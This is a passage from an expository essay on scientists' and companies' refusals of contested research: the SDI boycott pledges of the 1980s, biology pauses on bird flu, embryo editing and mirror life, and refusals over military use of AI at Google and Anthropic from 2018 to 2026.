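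Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that the money was itself a product of politics, so scientists could resist it and tell their colleagues why. He agreed that organised resistance could harm academic life, but thought that an uncontrolled nuclear arms race could destroy the universities. His reply does not address Ruina's argument as it applies to a colleague who sincerely believes that missile defence would make war less likely.

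Kistiakowsky's better reply, published in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986), was that SDI's money would restrict research too. The office chose projects for their usefulness to the programme, and its briefing paper suggested that professors, and possibly some graduate students, obtain security clearances. Because so much of the new money was in a few fields, students would have less choice of thesis topic.

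Unlike the German civil clauses, the pledge left colleagues free to take SDI money. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from campus but dropped the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, thought they did so because a ban would have been an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. The Tufts University faculty voted for a ban in October 1985, but the vote was not binding and the administration declined to follow it. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that 57% of the American Mathematical Society members who voted backed a milder resolution, which said that the society would not support SDI and that nobody representing it would seek SDI money.

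### Britain, Canada, Japan and West Germany

British scientists began circulating a pledge in May 1986. By early November it had reached at least 30 departments at 24 universities, and 545 of the 1,051 scientists in those departments had signed, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*. The pledge closely follows the wording of a petition from computer scientists at Berkeley, preserved in the University of Auckland's *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*.

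The British government had already agreed in December 1985 to take part in SDI. By the autumn of 1986 Britain had won £25.7 million in contracts, of which £8 million went to government laboratories, and the American defence secretary brought another $10 million that December. Signers could deprive their own departments of this money but could not stop government laboratories from accepting it.

By early 1988 more than 12,000 people worldwide had signed the pledge, including over 7,000 in the United States, more than 3,000 in Japan, 1,300 in Canada and 750 in England. These four countries account for nearly the whole total. Canadians also ran their own petitions. By autumn 1985, 750 science and engineering faculty members had signed a national one, which called SDI a violation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

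In Japan the pledge fitted the Science Council's long-standing vow against research for war. Astronomers there started a separate petition after an observatory at Nobeyama received an invitation to a conference sponsored by NASA and the Pentagon. The conference was about a new receiver for very short radio waves, which would have helped astronomers but might also have helped to detect missiles. Japan Press Weekly's *People's joint struggle in 1980s block military use of outer space* (2016), from a news service close to the Communist Party, reports that 510 members of the Astronomical Society of Japan, more than 80% of the membership, signed in 1987. The observatory banned military use of its equipment in 1993.

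In September 1986, the Japanese government nevertheless let companies and public institutions join the research, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Japan OKs Research on 'Star Wars'*. Most of the country's major electronics companies had expressed interest, according to The Scientist's *Japan Struggles to Fit Into Agreement on SDI*.

West Germany had prominent critics of SDI but apparently no comparable refusal pledge. The physicist Dürr (1985) warned trade unionists in Düsseldorf that some of the programme's most publicised features might be a smokescreen for its real aims. The Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Approves 'Star Wars' Role for Private Sector* reported that the government would let companies bid for contracts but would not subsidise them. The government then signed agreements with Washington. In the SPD parliamentary group's *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der SPD* (1986), the opposition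 Social Democrats could only ask parliament to regret the agreements.

### Soviet scientists against the American programme

Soviet scientists also campaigned against SDI, with their government's approval. After Reagan's speech, Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, founded a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Space Research Institute, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that he became its vice-chairman by invitation. According to Physics Today, Soviet scientists now tried to convince Washington, through American scientists, that missile defences were dangerous, a reversal of the Pugwash debates of the 1960s. They also met Teller, one of SDI's best-known supporters.

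None of this involved refusing work. Velikhov and Sagdeev appeared at a Moscow press conference with a general from the Soviet general staff. Velikhov said the Soviet Union would not join in such "adventures" but that its scientists were developing countermeasures twice as cost-effective as SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. In December 1986 a panel of leading researchers published a list of possible responses, including orbiting mines, lasers and new missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

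The Soviet Union also had missile-defence research. According to an American document in the collection of the Reagan Library (2025), which argues for SDI and may exaggerate, the Soviet laser effort alone employed more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. No public refusal by any of these people is known, and they had good reason to avoid one, since Andrei Sakharov was held in exile in Gorky until the end of 1986. In April 1986, the Berkeley physicist Charles Schwartz proposed a worldwide physicists' strike against the arms race. Soviet physicists could hardly have joined it, and even his American audience responded with little more than friendly tolerance.

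Soviet scientists may have achieved more by giving advice. In *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989), Velikhov credits them with persuading the leadership to play down missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s. He was not a neutral witness, but Mikhail Gorbachev was open to such arguments. According to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, he asked his advisers in March 1986 whether they should be less afraid of SDI. If Velikhov is right, scientists who could not safely refuse still helped to restrain their own government's programme. The American pledge withdrew too little labour to give the Soviet Union any noticeable advantage.

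### Whether the pledge moved Congress

Kogut hoped that slowing SDI's growth would give Congress time to reassess the programme and cancel it. Congress did slow that growth, providing about $3.1 billion for 1986, 26% less than the $4.17 billion the administration had requested, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. For 1987 the administration wanted $4.8 billion for the Pentagon's share alone, and 48 senators urged their colleagues to hold that to about $3 billion. Physics Today reported that the 1986 cuts forced managers to limit several technologies and give up some alternative approaches, so the pledge constrained the research if it caused those cuts.

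The best evidence that the boycott mattered comes from SDI's director, General James Abrahamson. In the autumn of 1985 he said that only a very few "diehards" opposed the programme. A year later he admitted that the signature campaign was "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. This admission deserves more weight than his office's statement in October 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact", because he made it against his own interest.

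Some congressional aides told Science for the People that the boycott was the biggest thing so far in the debate over SDI, while others could not separate its effect from that of other scientific criticism. The magazine's article was sympathetic to the boycott and sometimes careless about such effects. For example, it claims that the 1957 declaration by 18 West German physicists "completely killed" a government bomb project, although nobody had been offering them work on a bomb.

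Congress had other reasons to cut SDI funding. It was worried about the budget deficit and had passed a law to reduce it. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, and other rockets failed, which made a space-based defence look less practical. Aides to three senators interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI and found nothing to justify official claims of breakthroughs.

The two senators who led the coalition for a smaller budget publicised the laboratory scientists' letter at their news conference in June 1986. SDI's supporters often argued that outsiders could not judge the programme because so much about it was secret, but they could not easily say this of people who worked on it. The scientists also asked for roughly what the senators wanted, a smaller research programme, whereas those who signed the pledge condemned SDI altogether.

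The pledge probably made it easier to vote for cuts that many members of Congress already had reasons to support, but its separate effect is impossible to measure. The research continued with about three times its 1983 funding. The United States ended SDI in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, without having deployed a defence in space.

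## Biologists' pauses since 2012: flu viruses, embryo editing and mirror life

Chinese biologists have been in an easier position than Soviet weapons scientists were, at least during the research pauses of the past fifteen years. Those pauses concerned bird flu, the editing of human embryos, and "mirror life", organisms that nobody has yet built. None of this work was openly military, so a Chinese scientist could support restraint without opposing the state.

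### The bird flu pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. Critics feared an accident, or that somebody would copy the work to make a weapon. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (2012). According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the moratorium covered both research that would make the virus more transmissible in mammals and experiments with the viruses the two teams had already made.

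The 39 signers worked in the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Japan, mainland China and Hong Kong. The three from the mainland were Hualan Chen in Harbin, Jinhua Liu in Beijing and Xiufan Liu in Yangzhou, all at state institutions.

The pause lasted just over a year, six times as long as planned. By October 2012 three signers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, wanted to end it. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, they pointed out that some governments had reviewed their safety rules. Canada required the highest level of laboratory containment, while the Dutch government's advisers still accepted a strengthened version of the level below.

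Forty scientists ended the moratorium on 23 January 2013. Their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, said the moratorium's aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. Work was to resume only where a government had set clear rules, and the United States, the largest funder of flu research, had not yet done so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. Fouchier could restart under his Dutch permit while Kawaoka's Wisconsin laboratory waited. The US health department issued its rules for funding such work a month later.

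The moratorium constrained its signers by delaying experiments they wanted to do. Nobody has shown that a laboratory in China or elsewhere broke it. In May 2013 Chen's team published a study of hybrid flu viruses that Robert May, a former president of Britain's Royal Society, called "appallingly irresponsible". The pause had ended by the time the study was published, but we can't tell from the publication date when the experiments took place.

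The field was small and close-knit, as in 1974, which helped. The American government later used its position as a funder more directly. From October 2014 to December 2017, it withheld money from certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. Privately funded laboratories could legally have continued them.

### A summit and a forged certificate

Editing an embryo's DNA can change every cell of the future child, who may pass the change on. In April 2015 scientists in Guangzhou published the first known attempt, on embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Royal Society and two American academies held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee concluded that laboratory research could continue, but that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" to pregnancies until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to its use.

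The committee avoided the word "moratorium", and no scientist signed a promise. The committee also did not say who would decide when the conditions in its statement had been met. In a 2017 report, the American academies accepted that trials might one day be permissible, but only for serious diseases and only if parents had no reasonable alternative.

On 25 November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors could already keep a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the experiment did not meet the 2017 report's condition that there be no alternative. A third edited child was born in 2019.

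He Jiankui claimed ethics approval for his embryo-editing experiment on the basis of a certificate, dated March 2017, from a private maternity hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital said that its committee had never met to discuss the project and that it suspected the signatures were forged. Investigators from Guangdong province later concluded that He had forged the ethics papers. His group had also sent other men to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers, whom Chinese rules excluded from fertility treatment. Some of the doctors did not know that they were implanting edited embryos. The consent form described the experiment as a project to develop an AIDS vaccine. He did not enter the experiment in China's public register of trials until November 2018, some 20 months after the date on the certificate.

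### The people who knew

Several American scientists knew more than the Shenzhen doctors did. Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor, told the Associated Press he had been in China when participants gave their consent. Deem's lawyers later said he had done no human research on the project. Stephen Quake of Stanford heard about He's plans and urged him to get ethics approval, and Matthew Porteus, also at Stanford, told him in early 2018 that the idea was reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate in Massachusetts, learned of the pregnancy by email in April. Mello objected to the experiment, adding "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this", and remained an adviser to one of He's companies for months.

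None of them raised the alarm in public, though they could have done so without losing a job, a passport or a grant, unlike a junior member of He's team. Porteus thought he had talked He out of the experiment, and others felt bound by confidentiality. They also had no obvious place to report an experiment planned in another country. Stanford investigated and cleared its staff in 2019. In 2021, an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a confidential system for reporting such experiments.

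A norm that depends on colleagues' disapproval works only if at least one colleague speaks up in time. In this case, the people who disapproved told He Jiankui privately, and he could ignore them.

### The Chinese response

The day after the news broke, 122 Chinese scientists published a joint statement that called the experiment crazy and said its ethics review was one in name only. They also feared for the reputation of Chinese science. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, had praised the births as a milestone on its website and then deleted the article, so the government's position was not yet obvious. Still, the signers were condemning one scientist who had embarrassed the country, which was much safer than condemning a government programme.

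The state then moved quickly:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2018 | The science ministry orders a halt to the work |
| 21 January 2019 | Provincial investigators publish their findings, and the university dismisses He |
| 30 December 2019 | A Shenzhen court sentences He to three years in prison and fines him 3 million yuan (about $430,000); two colleagues receive lesser sentences |
| 1 January 2021 | A new civil code requires research on human genes and embryos to respect the law, health and ethics |
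| 1 March 2021 | Implanting an edited human embryo becomes a specific crime, with up to seven years in prison |
| July 2024 | Ethics guidelines from the science ministry rule out clinical research with edited embryos |

China banned the use of edited embryos for reproduction in 2003, but the ban carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally.

All of this came after the births. A more recent case, which did not involve embryos, suggests that the state still finds it easier to punish researchers than to prevent harm. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that a six-year-old girl died in 2025 after an experimental gene-editing treatment in Shanghai for a condition that did not threaten her life. The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026)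 reports that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the study despite insufficient safety evidence, and that the researchers left her death out of their published paper. In November 2026, the authorities fired the two lead researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years.

In both cases, foreign journalists broke the story. MIT Technology Review found He's trial in the public register, and *Science* and Retraction Watch, a site that tracks flawed research, revealed the girl's death in July 2026. The investigation in Shanghai took less than four months after that. A government can't punish violations it doesn't hear about, and in China both the hospital and the local press may have reasons to keep quiet. The rules that took effect in May 2026 restrict such trials to leading hospitals and raise the penalties, but The Straits Times does not mention any new protection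 for people who report a problem.

Longer prison sentences should deter someone like He Jiankui, who wanted fame and had to reveal his experiment to get it. They would do less to deter a clinic that earned its money from parents and promised them privacy.

### A Russian scientist asks first

In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, told *Nature* that he was considering implanting edited embryos. Rebrikov first proposed making the same edit as He Jiankui, but for women with HIV, and later turned to couples who would otherwise pass on a form of inherited deafness. Russian law was unclear on whether this was allowed, and Rebrikov said he would seek official approval.

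That October the health ministry called clinical use premature, in line with the WHO's position. Rebrikov continued with laboratory research, and nobody has reported a pregnancy. The ministry's answer probably mattered more than the loud objections of foreign colleagues, since he had shown little sign of giving way to them. But he worked at a state university and a state fertility centre, and officials who wanted a Russian first could have given him permission and money instead.

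### The American start-ups

In the United States, a clause in the annual spending bills bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any study that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has included it every year for about a decade. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University says in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) that the clause has "held a line". In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, but the full committee restored it within weeks. Without the clause, the FDA could consider applications but could still reject them.

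The clause does not stop privately funded laboratory work, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Jewish World Review. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company to create gene-edited babies, the first company to state that aim publicly, according to NPR (2025). Tie wanted to do the work openly, "in the light".

Embryo-editing companies have had a poor start. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Tie's company, Manhattan Genomics, closed after about four months because its founders fell out. Bootstrap Bio, in California, ran out of money in late 2025. A third company, Preventive, appeared in October 2025 with $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In March 2026 Tie founded another company, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and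 under independent ethics oversight. By September it was testing its method on cells, and *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company thought it might be time to reconsider the ban.

Other founders have looked abroad. Bootstrap Bio considered testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and Preventive reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates for its experiments. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, another entrepreneur said that with enough money somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. A month earlier, the leaders of three gene-therapy organisations had estimated that research into the risks alone would take much more than a decade, and called for a ten-year global ban.

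Very few couples need embryo editing to have a healthy child, because most carriers of a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that this would be impossible for fewer than a dozen American births a year. A company that wants a large market would therefore have to edit embryos that parents could have screened instead, or offer traits such as height and intelligence. Some founders openly want to offer such traits, although editing may not work for traits that depend on so many genes.

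American scientists no longer agree either. One of the inventors of prime editing, a more precise technique, advises Preventive. So does Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon who wants to begin with the rare couples who have no alternative. But the Broad Institute, which licenses prime editing, forbids its licensees to use it for heritable changes. A patent holder can thus enforce a norm against a private company even where scientists disagree, at least in countries where the patent applies.

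### What the state can enforce

A centralised state can enforce scientists' restraint quickly once it knows about a violation and agrees that it is one. China imprisoned He Jiankui 13 months after his announcement and made his experiment a specific crime 14 months after that. But the only three gene-edited children known anywhere were born in China. Private money was a problem there as well as in the United States, since He Jiankui held shares in private companies and raised money for the experiment himself.

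The gap exists in the United States, but it has not yet led to a known pregnancy. Congress closed the normal route to patients before any company had asked to use it. Companies can still lobby to change the law or go to a country with weaker rules. The Chinese and U.S. governments cannot easily police a clinic in Honduras, but either could pass a law to punish its own citizens for working there.

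After his release in 2022, He Jiankui returned to gene-editing research in China, and in June 2025 he announced plans to open a laboratory in Austin, Texas, according to the Bloomberg report.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of DNA and builds its proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems might fail to stop it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread widely through people, animals and crops. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts its creation perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

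Some of the scientists who now warn against mirror bacteria once wanted to make them. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites, according to MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria without new evidence that they would be safe. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had already halted her research towards a mirror cell, ZME Science reports.

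Her decision stopped research already under way, so the norm has constrained at least one laboratory. Most other biologists gave up only a distant possibility. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) found no group known to be trying to build a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded related projects, some as recently as 2019.

In February 2025, participants at a meeting at Asilomar, 50 years after the original conference there, called for nobody to create mirror life. Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that some funders have ruled out paying for such work and that a UNESCO committee has called for a moratorium. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research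 institute, has convened an international group to recommend how governments can prevent its creation.

Scientists disagree more about where research towards a mirror cell should stop. Mirror versions of proteins may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the tools for making them in quantity would also be steps towards a mirror cell. Drug researchers would lose nothing if only the cell itself were banned, but a ban on the tools might end work that has taken a whole career.

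Chinese scientists have taken different positions on mirror life. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* lists China among the nine countries where the scientists who wrote the warning worked. Those in China included researchers at Tianjin University and at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, who leads one of the most advanced laboratories working on mirror molecules, did not sign. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) placed mirror life "on the distant horizon" and called for a rational debate that includes divergent views. A review by Chen, Han and Mu, medical and university researchers in Beijing and Hong Kong, proposed rules that become stricter as the risk rises, which would allow the safer research.

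The split over mirror life is less national than it appears in *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026), in which the technology newsletter SNS presented Zhu as the one leading scientist who does not want to stop. The 2024 warning did not ask anyone to give up mirror molecules. Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life* (2025) noted before the Manchester meeting that some Western researchers also want to protect work on them. Zhu can keep studying molecules without breaking the norm against building an organism.

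The pause on mirror life will be tested if a laboratory gets close to making all the machinery a mirror cell would need to build its own proteins. China's government could then order a university like Westlake to stop, if it agreed with the foreign scientists about the danger. It might instead see a promising drug industry that its competitors had given up. In the United States, refusing public grants would stop most university laboratories, but not a drug company with its own money.

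## Refusal inside American and British AI companies, 2018–2026

An engineer at an AI company who objects to a contract has to refuse an employer, whereas a biologist who turns down a public grant usually keeps the laboratory and the salary. American and British law leaves engineers free to refuse, and Google employees have tested how much refusal achieves since 2018. In 2026 Anthropic itself refused to allow two uses of its AI and sued the American government over the consequences.

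### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained image-recognition software on labelled frames until it could mark vehicles, buildings and people in new footage, and analysts checked the results. Google supplied machine-learning tools under a contract reportedly worth at least $9 million. The company stressed that the software only flagged images for people to review. Critics among its employees replied that the military could easily use the finished product to help launch weapons.

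In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". The number of signers later reached roughly 4,000, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, or about one in twenty of the 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

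The protest constrained Google, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Palantir took over much of the work. Besides sorting drone video, its Maven Smart System now combines information from many sources and helps officers choose targets. An NBC investigation, cited in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, found that the system had played a role in American and Israeli attacks on Iran. Google's departure may have delayed the project somewhat in 2018 and 2019, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

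### Google's rule against weapons

A week after giving up Maven, Google published a set of AI principles. A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. These limits were narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that the employees had asked for.

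In October 2018, Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner (2026) credits Google's AI principles in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. At the time, Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The principles probably contributed, but Google might have lost or abandoned the bid without them.

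Google removed both exclusions on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Google would now judge whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweighed its foreseeable risks. Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until 2026, objects that this is not a principle, because nobody can break a promise to decide later. The employees who had won the exclusions in 2018 had no vote on their removal.

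### What Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is unusually well documented because the company's lawsuit made private emails public. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

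In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand in January 2026 to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on killing without human control and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible a kind of surveillance that existing laws were not written for.

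Anthropic's refusal was much narrower than the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. The company allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei even offered to help with research to make fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. A signatory of the 2018 pledge would have broken it by making that offer.

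The two restrictions were also only contractual. Once the Pentagon had a copy of Claude, Anthropic could neither see what officers asked it nor switch it off. The company had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract, much as readers of a refusal pledge have to trust the signers to keep their word.

### An ultimatum and a blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that using the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the label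 implied that the company was a danger to it.

Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic answered the same day that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

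The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's post. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the letter affected customers only where they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover, and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message about the dispute. The company depended on goodwill in Washington, and so evidently had less freedom to be blunt than a professor would.

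The Pentagon had a replacement within hours, when OpenAI announced an agreement on the day of the deadline. OpenAI said the agreement protected the same two limits, although some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms by May. Anthropic's refusal deprived the Pentagon of a supplier it valued and perhaps improved the wording of a rival's contract, but nobody has shown that the refusal stopped or delayed an autonomous weapon.

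### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, so the company went to two courts. The California court considered the blacklisting under the first law, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. The appeals court in Washington considered the blacklisting under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

| Date in 2026 | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
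|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for a review |
| 26 March | Suspends the government's measures | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. The Pentagon's main evidence was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the date on that memorandum, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "I think we are very close here." Officials do not normally negotiate with a company they believe to be a saboteur,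 and Lin concluded that the Pentagon did not believe Anthropic was one.

The majority in Washington gave much more weight to the military's judgement. The judges had already contrasted "financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of managing the Pentagon's AI supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In September the majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals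 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The government's supporters have a serious argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, argues that a vendor who can attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters. This is a good reason for an army to buy from somebody else, but a weaker reason for telling its other suppliers to stay away from the vendor altogether.

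The rulings conflict, but both stand because they concern different laws. The California judgment still blocks the government-wide ban, and the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own purchases. In late November, the full appeals court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

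### Help from rival companies

Thirty-eight people who worked on AI at other companies signed a brief to the California court in support of Anthropic. They argued that the penalties would frighten experts away from debating the dangers of AI, and Judge Lin cited them when she found that the measures would deter people from speaking. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington. They signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit their employers to anything.

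Eighteen of the signers came from Google DeepMind, and Turner had recruited eight of them. The most important signature was that of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had also signed the 2018 pledge and was the only one of the company's top executives to break its silence. *The New York Times* reported in March that the brief, along with memories of Maven, had made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google because it might back out again. The 2018 protest was still affecting Google's negotiations with the Pentagon eight years later.

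### The campaign inside Google

Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after federal immigration agents had shot two people dead. He first sought to end Google's contracts with the agencies involved. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he shifted to trying to stop Google from accepting the same terms. He expected that neither a petition nor even the departure of a hundred ordinary engineers would sway Google. But he reasoned that a few people in AI are very hard to replace, so he might need only ten of them, or even one.

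Turner chose Dean, who co-led Google's main AI project, Gemini. About 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division signed an internal petition asking Dean to resist a deal. Several senior colleagues told Turner privately that they would resist the deal if Dean did, which amounts to a conditional pledge. Turner designed his plan not to depend on them, because Pichai could break up a coalition of five by offering some members large retention bonuses, since none of them could be sure how firmly the others would hold.

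Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page counter-proposal, so that Pichai could not settle the matter with vague promises. The contract would have allowed missile defence but excluded targeting without human control. A seven-member review body, including two people from Google's cloud business, would have advised on such contracts. The body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days, but Google would have had to tell its AI staff once a year if it had overruled the body's advice. Dean did not take up the plan over lunch in March. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment.

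Stuart Russell, a prominent academic who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed at a conference in Paris to seek a statement from the association he chaired. The association promised to poll its members, then dropped the plan. The office of Yoshua Bengio, another prominent academic, also declined to make a statement. This account is Turner's, and he warns in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that readers cannot verify his characterisations.

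In late April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. About 20 of them were directors and vice-presidents who signed openly. Within days the press reported that Google had signed a deal. Turner learned of it from a group chat just before midnight. He writes in a shorter account for the newsletter Transformer that Google never announced the deal to its staff.

In his reading, Google has no veto over how the Pentagon uses Gemini, has agreed to adjust safety filters at the government's request, and has only a non-binding clause on what the military "should not" do. The campaign therefore did not stop Google from signing or, as far as anyone can tell, change the wording. It may have delayed the deal, which took two more months after journalists described Google as close to one in late February. Turner thinks the Pentagon's doubts explain part of the delay. He is not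 a neutral judge of his own campaign, but the report in *The New York Times* supports him.

### Google's reasons

Hassabis told employees that Google's principles had not changed and that the company still weighed every project. He believes Google has to work with governments for democratic values to prevail. Managers also pointed out that the military would use Gemini only through a programming interface and would not receive the model itself. Turner suspects that this interface runs on servers inside a sealed military network, in which case Google could not see the requests and the assurance would mean little.

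Google's defenders can point to at least one case where its internal ethics review seems to have worked. In 2026 the company withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after such a review. A firm that keeps working with the Pentagon can still turn down particular projects, and perhaps has more influence there than one that has left. But the review works only if Google knows what the customer intends, and a contract for all lawful uses does not require an officer to tell the company that Gemini is helping to choose targets.

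Another reason Hassabis distrusts formal safeguards is that he once tried to give DeepMind a semi-independent legal structure and Pichai refused. He now doubts that a governance board would act well under real pressure, and prefers to take part in decisions himself. Turner replies that an executive with shares and old friendships in the company faces the same pressure, and that outsiders can't see how that executive makes decisions.

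### Three departures

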